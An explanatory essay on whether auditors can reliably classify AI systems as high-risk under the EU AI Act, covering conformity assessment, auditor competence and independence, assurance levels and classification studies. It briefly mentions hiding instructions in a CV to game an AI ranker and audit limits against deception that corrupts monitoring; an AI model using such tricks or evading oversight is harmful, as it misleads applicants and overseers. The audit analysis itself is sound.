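# Whether AI auditors can be competent enough to classify high-risk systems, and what should happen when they cannot

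## What does it mean to audit an AI system and class it as high-risk?

Many employers use artificial intelligence (AI) software to handle job applications. Under the European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in August 2024, somebody has to decide whether each such product is "high-risk". A high-risk system may go on sale only if the company behind it meets a long list of duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify some similar products differently. A tool that scores CVs and lists the five best candidates is high-risk, but one that reads the same CVs and files their contents in a searchable database is not. A program that writes job descriptions is high-risk if it works out the required qualifications itself or goes on to compare applicants' CVs with the description. It is not high-risk if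 it only writes up tasks and qualifications that a human recruiter has already fixed.

The product's name is not enough to classify the job-description program. Whoever classifies it has to find out what it does in a real recruitment process and know what the law counts as influence on a hiring decision. Lawmakers increasingly look to auditors to make or check such judgements. This raises the questions of whether auditors can be competent enough to say which systems are high-risk, and what should happen to a system when no available auditor can tell.

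Competence here means having the skill and methods to reach a correct judgement, given adequate access to the system. It is separate from independence. An independent auditor may not know how to test a language model, and the developer's own engineers may know how but have strong incentives not to test it thoroughly.

### Audits, evaluations and auditors

An audit is a systematic examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar definition and stresses that the subject can be a person, a department or a piece of software. It adds that before an audit can be meaningful, the parties must settle what the auditor examines, by which measures, and who is responsible for what. In a well-known audit from 2016, the news organisation ProPublica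 examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found racial bias against defendants of colour (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

An evaluation is narrower than an audit and tests what a model can do or tends to do. One example would be feeding the CV ranker a thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name. The result is evidence for an audit, but an auditor also has to examine matters that no test run exposes, such as where the training data came from and whether recruiters ever overrule the ranking.

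In EU law, a "conformity assessment" is the procedure by which a provider (roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) shows that a product meets the legal requirements before sale. For a high-risk AI system, the requirements cover risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. Mökander and colleagues, writing about the Commission's first proposal, count this procedure as a form of auditing. The final Act kept the procedure.

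On that reading, a company can audit itself. Verma and colleagues include independence in their definition of an audit but also discuss internal audits, so it seems clearer to treat independence as a matter of degree. Internal auditors, who work for the developer, can catch faults early, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not find them credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results. An outside firm hired by the developer has a reputation to protect, but the developer chose it and pays it. A regulator, a newspaper or a university group can examine a system without the developer's money, and sometimes without its permission. Verma and colleagues group the work of hired firms and unpaid researchers together as "external audits", which obscures who pays for each audit.

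The legal term "third-party" has the same weakness. A third-party auditor belongs neither to the developer nor to the user of the system, but the developer may well be paying for the audit. Under the Act, third-party conformity assessments are done by "notified bodies", organisations that an EU member state has designated for this work. In most cases the provider chooses which notified body to use.

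### Classing by use and classing by capability

People call an AI system high-risk for two different reasons. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, but it regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities. These models include the large language models behind chatbots.

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. The top tier is prohibited practices, such as reading employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems come next, and are lawful but carry strict duties. The third tier carries only transparency duties, such as a chatbot's duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. The fourth tier is all other systems, which the Act leaves alone.

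Two routes lead into the high-risk tier, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives the wording of both. One runs through product safety. It catches an AI system that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, provided that product law already demands a third-party assessment. An amending law of July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed this route a little. Software that only adds convenience or tunes performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas:

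- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and borders
- justice and democratic processes

The CV ranker enters through the employment entry, which names systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. A clause in the terms of service that forbids use in hiring doesn't either, if the provider's marketing invites that use. When several modules work together towards a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting a CV ranker into harmless-looking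 parts.

A provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate such things as their performance, reliability or health. The categories overlap enough that the Commission mixed up two of them in its draft, which exempts the CV-filing tool as a narrow procedural task but cites the point of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks. The mistake doesn't change the result for that tool, since a system needs to fit only one category.

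Under the Commission's guidelines, a system that meets any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3) is not high-risk. Although the Article refers to systems that pose no "significant risk of harm", there is no separate assessment of how dangerous the system is. The Commission wants the conditions interpreted narrowly, taking into account whether the system materially influences a decision. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. On this reading, legal classification is largely a matter of comparing a product's purpose and workings with a list. An examiner who is brilliant at machine learning but knows nothing about recruitment could easily misclassify a hiring tool.

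Technical classification is based on what a model can do, regardless of who sells it or for what purpose. A model belongs in a dangerous class if, for example, it can give real help with a serious cyberattack. The evidence comes mostly from evaluations. Testers might have the model try to break into a practice network and compare its success with a threshold set beforehand. The typical failure here is underestimating the model. Testers who instruct it badly, or give it too little time or too few tools, will see less than it can do and may put it in too low a class.

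The two classifications can give opposite results. A simple statistical program that ranks CVs is high-risk in law, although it could not help anybody attack a computer network. A model that can find and exploit software flaws may be sold purely as a programming assistant, a use not listed in Annex III. But if its provider markets the model as good for everything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission would deem its intended purpose to include them. The model would then be high-risk in law because somebody might use it to screen job applicants, regardless of its ability to break into networks.

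### Who decides today

Under the AI Act, the provider decides whether its own system is high-risk. A provider that claims an exemption must document, before sale, what the system is for, why it would otherwise be high-risk, which condition of Article 6(3) applies, and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. The national authorities that supervise products on the market can request the document at any time, re-examine the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. These checks can all take place after the system is in use.

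Conformity assessment does not catch systems wrongly treated as exempt, because it applies only to those already classed as high-risk. If the provider of a CV ranker wrongly decides its product is exempt, it can sell the product without an assessor examining it. Capability classes have no general equivalent of Annex III, and the developers of the largest models mostly apply thresholds they wrote themselves.

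Even when a provider classes its system as high-risk, often no outsider will examine it. The European Commission's *Article 43* page and the 2026 amendments give the following assessment routes, which providers will have to use once the postponed high-risk duties begin to apply in December 2027 and August 2028.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
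| Biometrics, where standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions, where the notified-body route applies | A public market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| The other seven areas of Annex III, including employment | The provider itself |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually a notified body |

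Harmonised standards are technical rules that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research, only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had been published by October 2026. Until the others are published, or the Commission issues common specifications instead, a maker of biometric systems could hardly qualify for self-assessment. A product manufacturer may skip the outside assessor only if its own sector's law allows that and it has applied standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements.

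If a notified body is involved, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office takes charge of any third-party assessment the Act requires when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model or runs it within a very large online platform or search engine. The provider still pays for the assessment, but the Commission entrusts it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task at once if it performs badly.

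The CV ranker is indisputably high-risk, yet it goes on the market on the strength of its provider's own assessment that it complies. Verma and colleagues list hiring and grading systems among those that notified bodies evaluate, but Article 43 assigns both to internal control. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement correctly. It argues that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight in fields such as education and employment, and calls for mandatory third-party audits. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company that might expect to gain from such a requirement. The objection does not depend on who makes it, though, and Mökander and colleagues had already asked for stronger safeguards around internal checks in 2021.

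In the passage on the European Commission's *Recital 125* page, lawmakers call third-party assessment important because these systems are complex and risky. But they limit it, at least at first, because of the current experience of professional certifiers in product safety and the different nature of the risks involved. Doubt about auditors' competence was therefore one reason to let providers assess themselves. The Commission may later extend the notified-body route to the other seven areas, but must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

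### Two ways to be wrong

An examiner who has to pass or fail a system can make two kinds of mistake.

| | The system is in fact dangerous | The system is in fact acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **The examiner passes it** | False clearance | Correct pass |
| **The examiner fails it** | Correct fail | False alarm |

False clearances and false alarms harm different people. Wrongly clearing a discriminatory CV ranker harms job applicants, most of whom will never learn why nobody called them. A false alarm about a sound product harms the provider, as well as the employers and applicants who would have been better off using it.

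An auditor's overall accuracy may not show how often they pass a dangerous system or fail a safe one. Suppose 20 of 100 CV-ranking systems discriminate unlawfully. An auditor who passes all 100 without examining any is right 80 times, raises no false alarms and catches none of the 20. A second auditor catches 16 of the 20 but wrongly fails 16 sound systems, and is also right 80 times. Judging an auditor's competence therefore requires both error rates and some idea of how common dangerous systems are among those audited.

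An AI system can be "high-risk" without being dangerous. A well-made CV ranker belongs in the high-risk class and should pass its assessment. If its provider wrongly leaves it out of that class, the provider has broken the law, but applicants may not be harmed. If the ranker also discriminates, the same misclassification wrongly clears a faulty system, and the error is hard to catch because the system skips the assessment that might have found the fault.

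The table omits the case where an examiner looks at a system and cannot tell whether it is dangerous. The system must still be either allowed or forbidden, so a default rule has to apply. If the default is to allow use, every dangerous system among the undecided cases becomes a false clearance, and if it is to forbid use, every acceptable one becomes a false alarm.

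## What does an auditor need in order to judge an AI system?

An auditor who cannot tell whether a CV-ranking system discriminates may lack skill, but may equally lack time, data or the freedom to report the findings. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine industries and groups an auditor's needs into four categories: competence, independence, access and resources. Access is how much of the relevant evidence the auditor can obtain. Resources are staff, money and computing power, and the flexibility to reallocate them.

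An auditor needs competence, access, time and independence, and having more of one does not make up for lacking another. Suppose a CV ranker marks down applicants with gaps in their employment history, and so shortlists fewer mothers. A university group with full access, plenty of time and no ties to the provider tests it by swapping male and female first names. The scores don't change, and the group passes the ranker because nobody on the team was competent enough to think of career gaps. A team that did think of them would still miss the fault if it had access only to a public demonstration version that ignores employment dates.

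Even experts with the right test and the right version can miss the same fault if they have too few resources. Say the ranker shortlists 20% of applicants without gaps and 16% of those with them. With 100 applications of each kind, the standard error of the difference (a measure of chance variation) is about five percentage points, which is larger than the real difference of four. With 5,000 of each kind, it falls below one point and the difference is easy to detect. Finally, a firm might find the fault but play it down and pass the product, because the provider will soon decide whether to hire it again.

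When auditors use AI models in their own work, their independence depends partly on those models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades independence on three scales: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The second scale matters because a second AI system catches fewer of the first one's misses when their errors are correlated. If each system misses a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.2, that is 4% when the misses are unrelated, 12% at a correlation of 0.5, and 20% when they coincide completely, in which case the second system adds nothing. Misses may coincide almost completely when the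 auditor's AI tools come from the same model family as the product. Even a top grade for independence does not make up for a badly designed audit, which Ghanem and Al-Bander say produces only "well-attested irrelevance".

### Why one firm seldom has all the skills

Even the career-gap fault takes several kinds of expertise to find and explain. Someone who knows recruitment has to suspect it. Writing pairs of applications that differ only in the gap requires skill in test design, and deciding how many pairs to run requires statistics. A machine-learning engineer can investigate whether the model learned the penalty from past hiring decisions, and whether it would infer the gap from other details if the provider removed the dates. A security specialist would try to push a CV up the ranking by hiding instructions in it. Someone with a governance background would ask who at the provider can stop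 a release and whether anyone has ever done so.

For the most advanced models, Stein and colleagues assign the work to compliance auditors, security professionals, machine-learning engineers, social scientists and specialists in fields such as biological weapons. Using pay as a rough measure of scarcity, they put a deep-learning engineer at $150,000 to $182,000 a year, compared with $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant. Faveri, Auld and Renckens reported in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (2024) that demand for AI audits already far exceeded the supply of people able to do them.

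The usual answer is that an auditor needs a team of specialists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit, with an accreditation scheme to certify each specialism. The lead auditor would still have to tell good specialist work from bad. It is also hard to find auditors who are both competent and independent, because many experts on the most advanced models own shares in the companies that build them. Excluding all of them might leave too few auditors, so the paper would bar only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the audited company and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

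Financial auditors can reuse their methods more easily than AI auditors can. Companies draw up their accounts in common formats, and an auditor who has learned to confirm bank balances, sample invoices and count stock at a furniture maker can do much the same at a brewery. Some AI audit work also carries over. Stein and colleagues consider audits of governance and security relatively mature because other industries have practised them for years. Tests of the AI system itself are harder to reuse. A test that uses paired CVs cannot be used on a program that reads X-rays, and the same product may need fresh tests after an update. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

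### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels apply to developers of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. At the higher levels, auditors examine the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may conclude | What can still escape |
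|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; company statements; a few interviews | Standard tests of this system revealed no glaring danger | Abilities that only skilled testing draws out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff from several departments | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
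| 3: high | Several years | The full internals of all models; training data; internal messages about safety; continuous monitoring | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and physical tests of hardware by several separate teams | The company is keeping its commitments, even allowing for determined attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

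The paper loosely estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2 and several million a year for levels 3 and 4. It recommends level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, it described level 1 as achievable and predicted that level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. It described levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, but said they might be in 2027 if large investments began soon.

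This is a large concession about how competent auditors are now. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. The paper's sample conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. Testers who get working attack code out of a model have shown that it belongs in a dangerous class, but failing to get any doesn't show that it belongs outside that class, because better testers might have succeeded. Clearing a model is therefore harder than showing it is dangerous, and clearance is what a developer hopes for when it pays for an audit. I would give the concession considerable weight, because several of the authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and have good reason to think well of auditing.

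Training more auditors would not close the gap by itself. The upper levels depend on immature techniques, such as cryptographic proof of how a developer used its computers, and on companies agreeing to open their records. The levels describe what an auditor has seen and how confident the auditor can be, not how often the auditor is right. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches and want funders to pay for measurements, such as tests of whether auditors with the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

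The scheme also matters for simpler products. Many providers build on another company's language model, and the authors argue that an audit of such a provider is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### Public or private auditors, and how many

Stein and colleagues studied who does the auditing in industries that are already audited. Eight of their nine cases are American: civil aviation, medical software, company accounts, credit ratings, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. They rated each case low, medium or high on seven factors, using rough proxies. For example, they used the length of international standards as a proxy for uncertainty about the risks, and the number of Google News results as a proxy for public concern. Public bodies tended to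 do more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were costly to verify, information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market.

From this pattern the authors derive a three-step procedure:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, given the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking the developer's claims and the sensitivity of the information. A critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
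2. Ask who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access. A large volume of audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose characteristics fit both answers.

For advanced AI, the procedure would directly involve public bodies in tests for critical risks when those tests require access to the model's internals. Private firms under public supervision would handle governance, most security audits and standard benchmarks.

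The study assumes that a regime works when the type of auditor suits the industry. It does not measure whether any of the nine regimes works, so its recommendation relies on what regulators already do. The ratings also don't settle how AI compares with the other industries. On a scale from 1 to 3, advanced AI scores anywhere from 1.7, a little above company accounts (1.43), to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity (2.66). The case for public auditors therefore depends on a separate judgement that AI's risks are near the upper end of that range.

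The estimate of how many staff a public body would need comes from dividing the number of relevant employees at each regulator by the revenue of the industry it regulates, then scaling the result to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Some of the ratios and the staff numbers they imply are listed below.

| Regime | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Scaled to $25 billion |
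|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 66.7 | about 1,670 |
| Civil aviation | 28.9 | about 720 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 13.6 | about 340 |
| Medical devices | 6.5 | about 160 |
| Credit ratings | 0.2 | about 5 |

The paper concludes that a jurisdiction like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI turns out to be as critical as aviation or nuclear energy. These figures are uncertain, partly because the nuclear ratio is based on 36 employees and a guess at how much plants spend on cybersecurity. The appendix's spending figure of $0.36 billion would give 100 staff per billion dollars instead of 67. The paper also acknowledges that revenue may be a poor guide to the demand for audits.

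Their other estimate starts from individual tasks. They expected that within one to three years, if the risks are high, four kinds of test would each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month for every new model or major update. These are attacks on the model by subject experts, attempts to draw out dangerous abilities or tendencies, studies of how people interact with the model, and studies of its wider social effects. A standard benchmark run would need only one to three people for a week.

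Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before release, reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole workforce at roughly 100. On the task-based estimate, 100 people who did nothing else could put about 30 models a year through the four demanding tests if the tests took the least staff time estimated, and three if they took the most, but the institute's staff also do research. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a pledge of an additional £120 million in the October 2026 budget.

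The American body is much smaller than the British one, although the estimate of hundreds was for an industry of American size. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the British ratio of money to technical staff, that would pay for about a dozen specialists. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

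*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The institute says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. Pay is another constraint. Outside the senior leadership, salaries do not exceed £145,000, and many employees gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there.

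The American centre's independence is in doubt. Stein and colleagues rate public bodies as highly independent because they work under public scrutiny, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its research. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News found that by November two former officials were describing an informal arrangement for the centre to report to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute its findings, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring it more money.

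### The missing pass mark

An auditor who meets all four requirements may still be unable to pass or fail a system. Suppose a team establishes beyond doubt that the CV ranker shortlists 20% of applicants without career gaps and 16% of those with them. Whether the system fails depends on a threshold that testing cannot reveal. Faveri and colleagues ask whether a system should pass at "50%, 80%, 81%, or some other threshold", and add that there are countless bias tests but no agreement on which suits which use. Two auditors could agree on every number and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can count the auditors' false clearances and false alarms, so their competence cannot be tested either.

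It is also often unclear what the auditor should examine. Faveri and colleagues list the system's purpose and data, the procedures for developing and testing it, and the organisation's management as possible objects of an audit. The choice can decide the result, because a provider with immaculate testing procedures might pass an audit of its management while selling a ranker that discriminates. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor at a large developer may approve the flagship chatbot without ever seeing a riskier internal version, or approve a safety filter that the company later relaxes. They would audit the whole company, which seems more practical for a handful of large developers than for every small firm that sells hiring software.

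For frontier AI, the same paper finds no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against, and no consensus on how large a change in a model should trigger a new audit. Existing laws generally require developers to have a safety policy but say little about what it must contain. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its own promises, but a company that promises little will pass easily.

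Fixed thresholds also have drawbacks. Companies may tune their products to the test, and standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour lasting general goals, with testing practices that auditors can adapt. This approach relies more on auditors' judgement, so they need more competence, which the profession is short of.

Experts can advise on how much discrimination or risk of cyberattack a society should accept, but the choice is political. Under one proposal, governments would set the acceptable level of risk in a given field, and private bodies would work out how to stay below it. An auditor could then measure a system against that limit and report that it is within the limit, exceeds it, or cannot be judged with the available methods.

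## How reliably are AI systems sorted into legal risk classes?

While the AI Act was still a draft, one team tried to sort ordinary business software into its risk classes and could not classify two in five systems. Legal classification should be the easy part of an auditor's work, because it requires only a good description of the product and a list of high-risk uses to compare it with. Auditors can do it without access to model weights or an agreed limit on acceptable risk.

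The appliedAI Initiative, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 systems under the EU AI Act in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). The systems came from a public library of examples covering ten business functions, from purchasing to legal work. For each one, appliedAI's staff asked whether it was an AI system as the Act defines the term, whether the Act applied to it, whether it was prohibited and, if not, whether it was high-risk. They worked mainly from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, noted where the Parliament and the Council wanted different wording, and checked the study with lawyers and EU officials.

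| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The share of high-risk systems could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. How often the classification was unclear varied widely by business function. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were plainly high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were plainly low-risk, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear.

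Much of the difficulty came from undefined terms. The draft treated "safety components" as high-risk, and appliedAI could not say whether software that spots damaged train parts in photographs counts as a component, although missed damage can be dangerous. The draft also covered systems used "on behalf of" law enforcement authorities, but it was unclear whether this included the systems banks use for legally required money-laundering checks. The study lists one bank's anti-money-laundering tool among the clear high-risk cases but also gives the same activity as an example of uncertainty.

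Some of the doubt looks excessive. One of the 42 unclear systems was a food company's chatbot that suggests recipes and explains how to peel a pineapple. appliedAI hesitated because the employment entry mentioned allocating "tasks" according to personal characteristics, though it conceded later in the study that private use of a cooking chatbot is probably not high-risk. In other cases, the descriptions were too thin. The 40% therefore reflects vague law, missing facts and caution. It also comes from a single team, so it doesn't measure how often classifiers disagree.

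### Do later classifiers agree?

appliedAI's non-profit subsidiary returned to the problem with the final text of the Act. For the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), software collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites of 628 German startups. Five language models voted on the class of each use, two experienced reviewers checked the labels, and each startup took the class of its riskiest use. The reviewers could not classify 69 startups, or 11%. Of the remaining 559, they put 142 (25%) in the high-risk class.

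The fall from 40% to 11% is only limited evidence that the final law is clear. A startup with one clearly high-risk product counts as classified, even if its other products are hard to classify. The team also ignored the exemption in Article 6(3), because the Commission had not yet explained how to apply it. The 2021 proposal did not contain that exemption, so neither appliedAI study tests it.

The language models' votes matched the final labels for 501 of the 559 startups. Of the 58 mistakes, 55 wrongly put a startup in the high-risk class, and the models missed none of the 142 that belonged there. That perfect score may be inflated, since the reviewers saw the models' answers before settling on their own and might easily have accepted a plausible "low-risk" label. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), an automated classifier missed 12% of the high-risk cases in a set of artificially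 generated scenarios.

Few studies directly compare how human experts classify the same system, and those are small. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts, none of them lawyers, to classify two open-source programs. All five called a program that ranks CVs high-risk. The other program marks out anatomical structures in medical scans and estimates body statistics from them. Three experts called it high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had chosen this program because the fact that decides its class was contestable, and the experts had seen an AI tool's verdict beforehand. The study shows that informed people can disagree about a real product, but not how often they do.

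Article 6 of the EU AI Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, with a comprehensive list of practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date, as Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* reported, and published a draft on 19 May. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who classify systems using the draft agree more often than those who don't use it.

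### A call router goes through Article 6

One of appliedAI's unclear cases is software that Swisscom, a Swiss telecommunications company, uses to send each incoming call to the employee likely to handle that kind of call best. Suppose a provider sells similar software to call centres in the EU and has to classify it under the final Act.

The product-safety route in Article 6(1) does not apply to call-routing software, because the software is not a machine, a medical device or a safety component of one. It can therefore only be high-risk under Annex III, whose employment entry includes systems that allocate tasks to workers "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics".

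Competent lawyers could disagree about whether call-routing software allocates tasks. One would say it does, because the employee has to answer the call and the software chose that employee based on past performance. Another would consider why task allocation is on the high-risk list. A Council draft of November 2022 explained that it is there because it affects people's careers. appliedAI inferred that an instruction is a "task" only if ignoring it would directly harm the worker's professional development. On that reading, a router whose choices never affect appraisals or pay might not be allocating tasks.

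If the router does fall under Annex III, the provider can still argue under Article 6(3) that putting calls into queues is a "narrow procedural task". The obvious reply is that Annex III lists allocation itself as the sensitive decision, so a program that decides who gets which work can hardly be preparing for that decision or refining it afterwards.

That argument may be unnecessary, because the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people. Whether the router profiles anyone depends on how it picks an employee.

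| What the router goes by | Allocation by personal traits? | Profiling? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caller's choice of department, and who is free | No | No | Not high-risk |
| A skill score from 1 to 5 that a supervisor typed in | Arguable | Arguable | Open |
| A forecast based on each employee's past calls | Yes | Yes | High-risk, if a call is a task |

If the router uses the supervisor's scores, our two lawyers might never agree. One would say that the supervisor did the evaluating and the software merely looks up a number, while the other would say that using the number to predict who will do best is itself an evaluation of a worker's performance. They could also disagree about the callers, because the exception refers to profiling "natural persons", not only workers. A router that uses a customer's history to guess whether he is about to cancel might therefore lose the exemption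 for profiling him.

More or less the same feature brings the router into Annex III and rules out the exemption, so its classification depends almost entirely on the meaning of "task". The appliedAI Institute's reviewers found the same pattern in shift-planning software, which might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers and high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. An auditor with access to the software can find out which it uses, but technical skill cannot establish whether a telephone call is a task.

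### What a decision diagram settles

Some of the confusion comes from the Act's structure, and a good chart can remove that part. *Rebuilding the pyramid* (Gasiola, 2025) turns the rules into a binary decision diagram, a flow chart in which every question has a yes-or-no answer and every path ends in exactly one class. The questions cover, in order, the prohibited practices and their exceptions, the product-safety route, Annex III, and whether the system poses a significant risk. The order matters because a system that is high-risk under the product-safety route cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption.

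The chart shows a class that is missing from the Commission's four-level pyramid. Gasiola calls this class "non-high risk". It covers systems that are not high-risk because their providers claim the exemption, but that those providers must still document and register. He also removes the transparency duties from the classification, because people must be told that a chatbot is a machine whether or not it is high-risk.

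Gasiola acknowledges that the diagram does not decide whether a particular product matches a use on the list, which was the difficulty with the call router. It also leaves out the steps for assessing significant risk. The diagram's last question is open to interpretation too. Gasiola regards the four conditions in Article 6(3) as examples and thinks a provider may justify an exemption on other grounds, while the Commission's draft guidelines treat them as the whole test.

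Gasiola never discusses the profiling exception, which is a serious omission. His worked example is a program that determines which applicants a university admits, and he ends by asking whether that use poses significant risks. Such a program would almost certainly evaluate applicants from their personal data, which would make it high-risk without further inquiry.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a decision tree that includes profiling and tested it with 78 employees of a large industrial company. They watched 11 of them classify real AI projects, while the other 67 used the tool alone. Several of the 11 made mistakes about prohibited practices because they considered how somebody might misuse the system instead of how it was meant to be used. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of those 21 named the question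 about product law, which few engineers could be expected to answer. It asks whether any of 20 EU laws applies and, if so, whether that law requires a third-party assessment.

When the researchers surveyed the employees they had watched, only half felt confident using the tool without help. Yet in the larger group, only six of 67 people opened an expert's contact details, which suggests that some people who need a lawyer will not ask for one. The researchers recorded difficulty and confidence but not whether answers were correct, so the study can't provide an error rate.

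### New York's missing audits

New York City has more experience with letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them. Its Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers have wide latitude to decide whether their tools qualify.

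For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18, or just under 5%, and notices from 13. The 373 employers without an audit report may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the definition. Outsiders, including a regulator that relies on public postings, cannot tell which, so the result does not prove non-compliance.

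In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one compliance problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. If all 17 were real, the department missed at least 16, though the count doesn't show how many companies were at fault.

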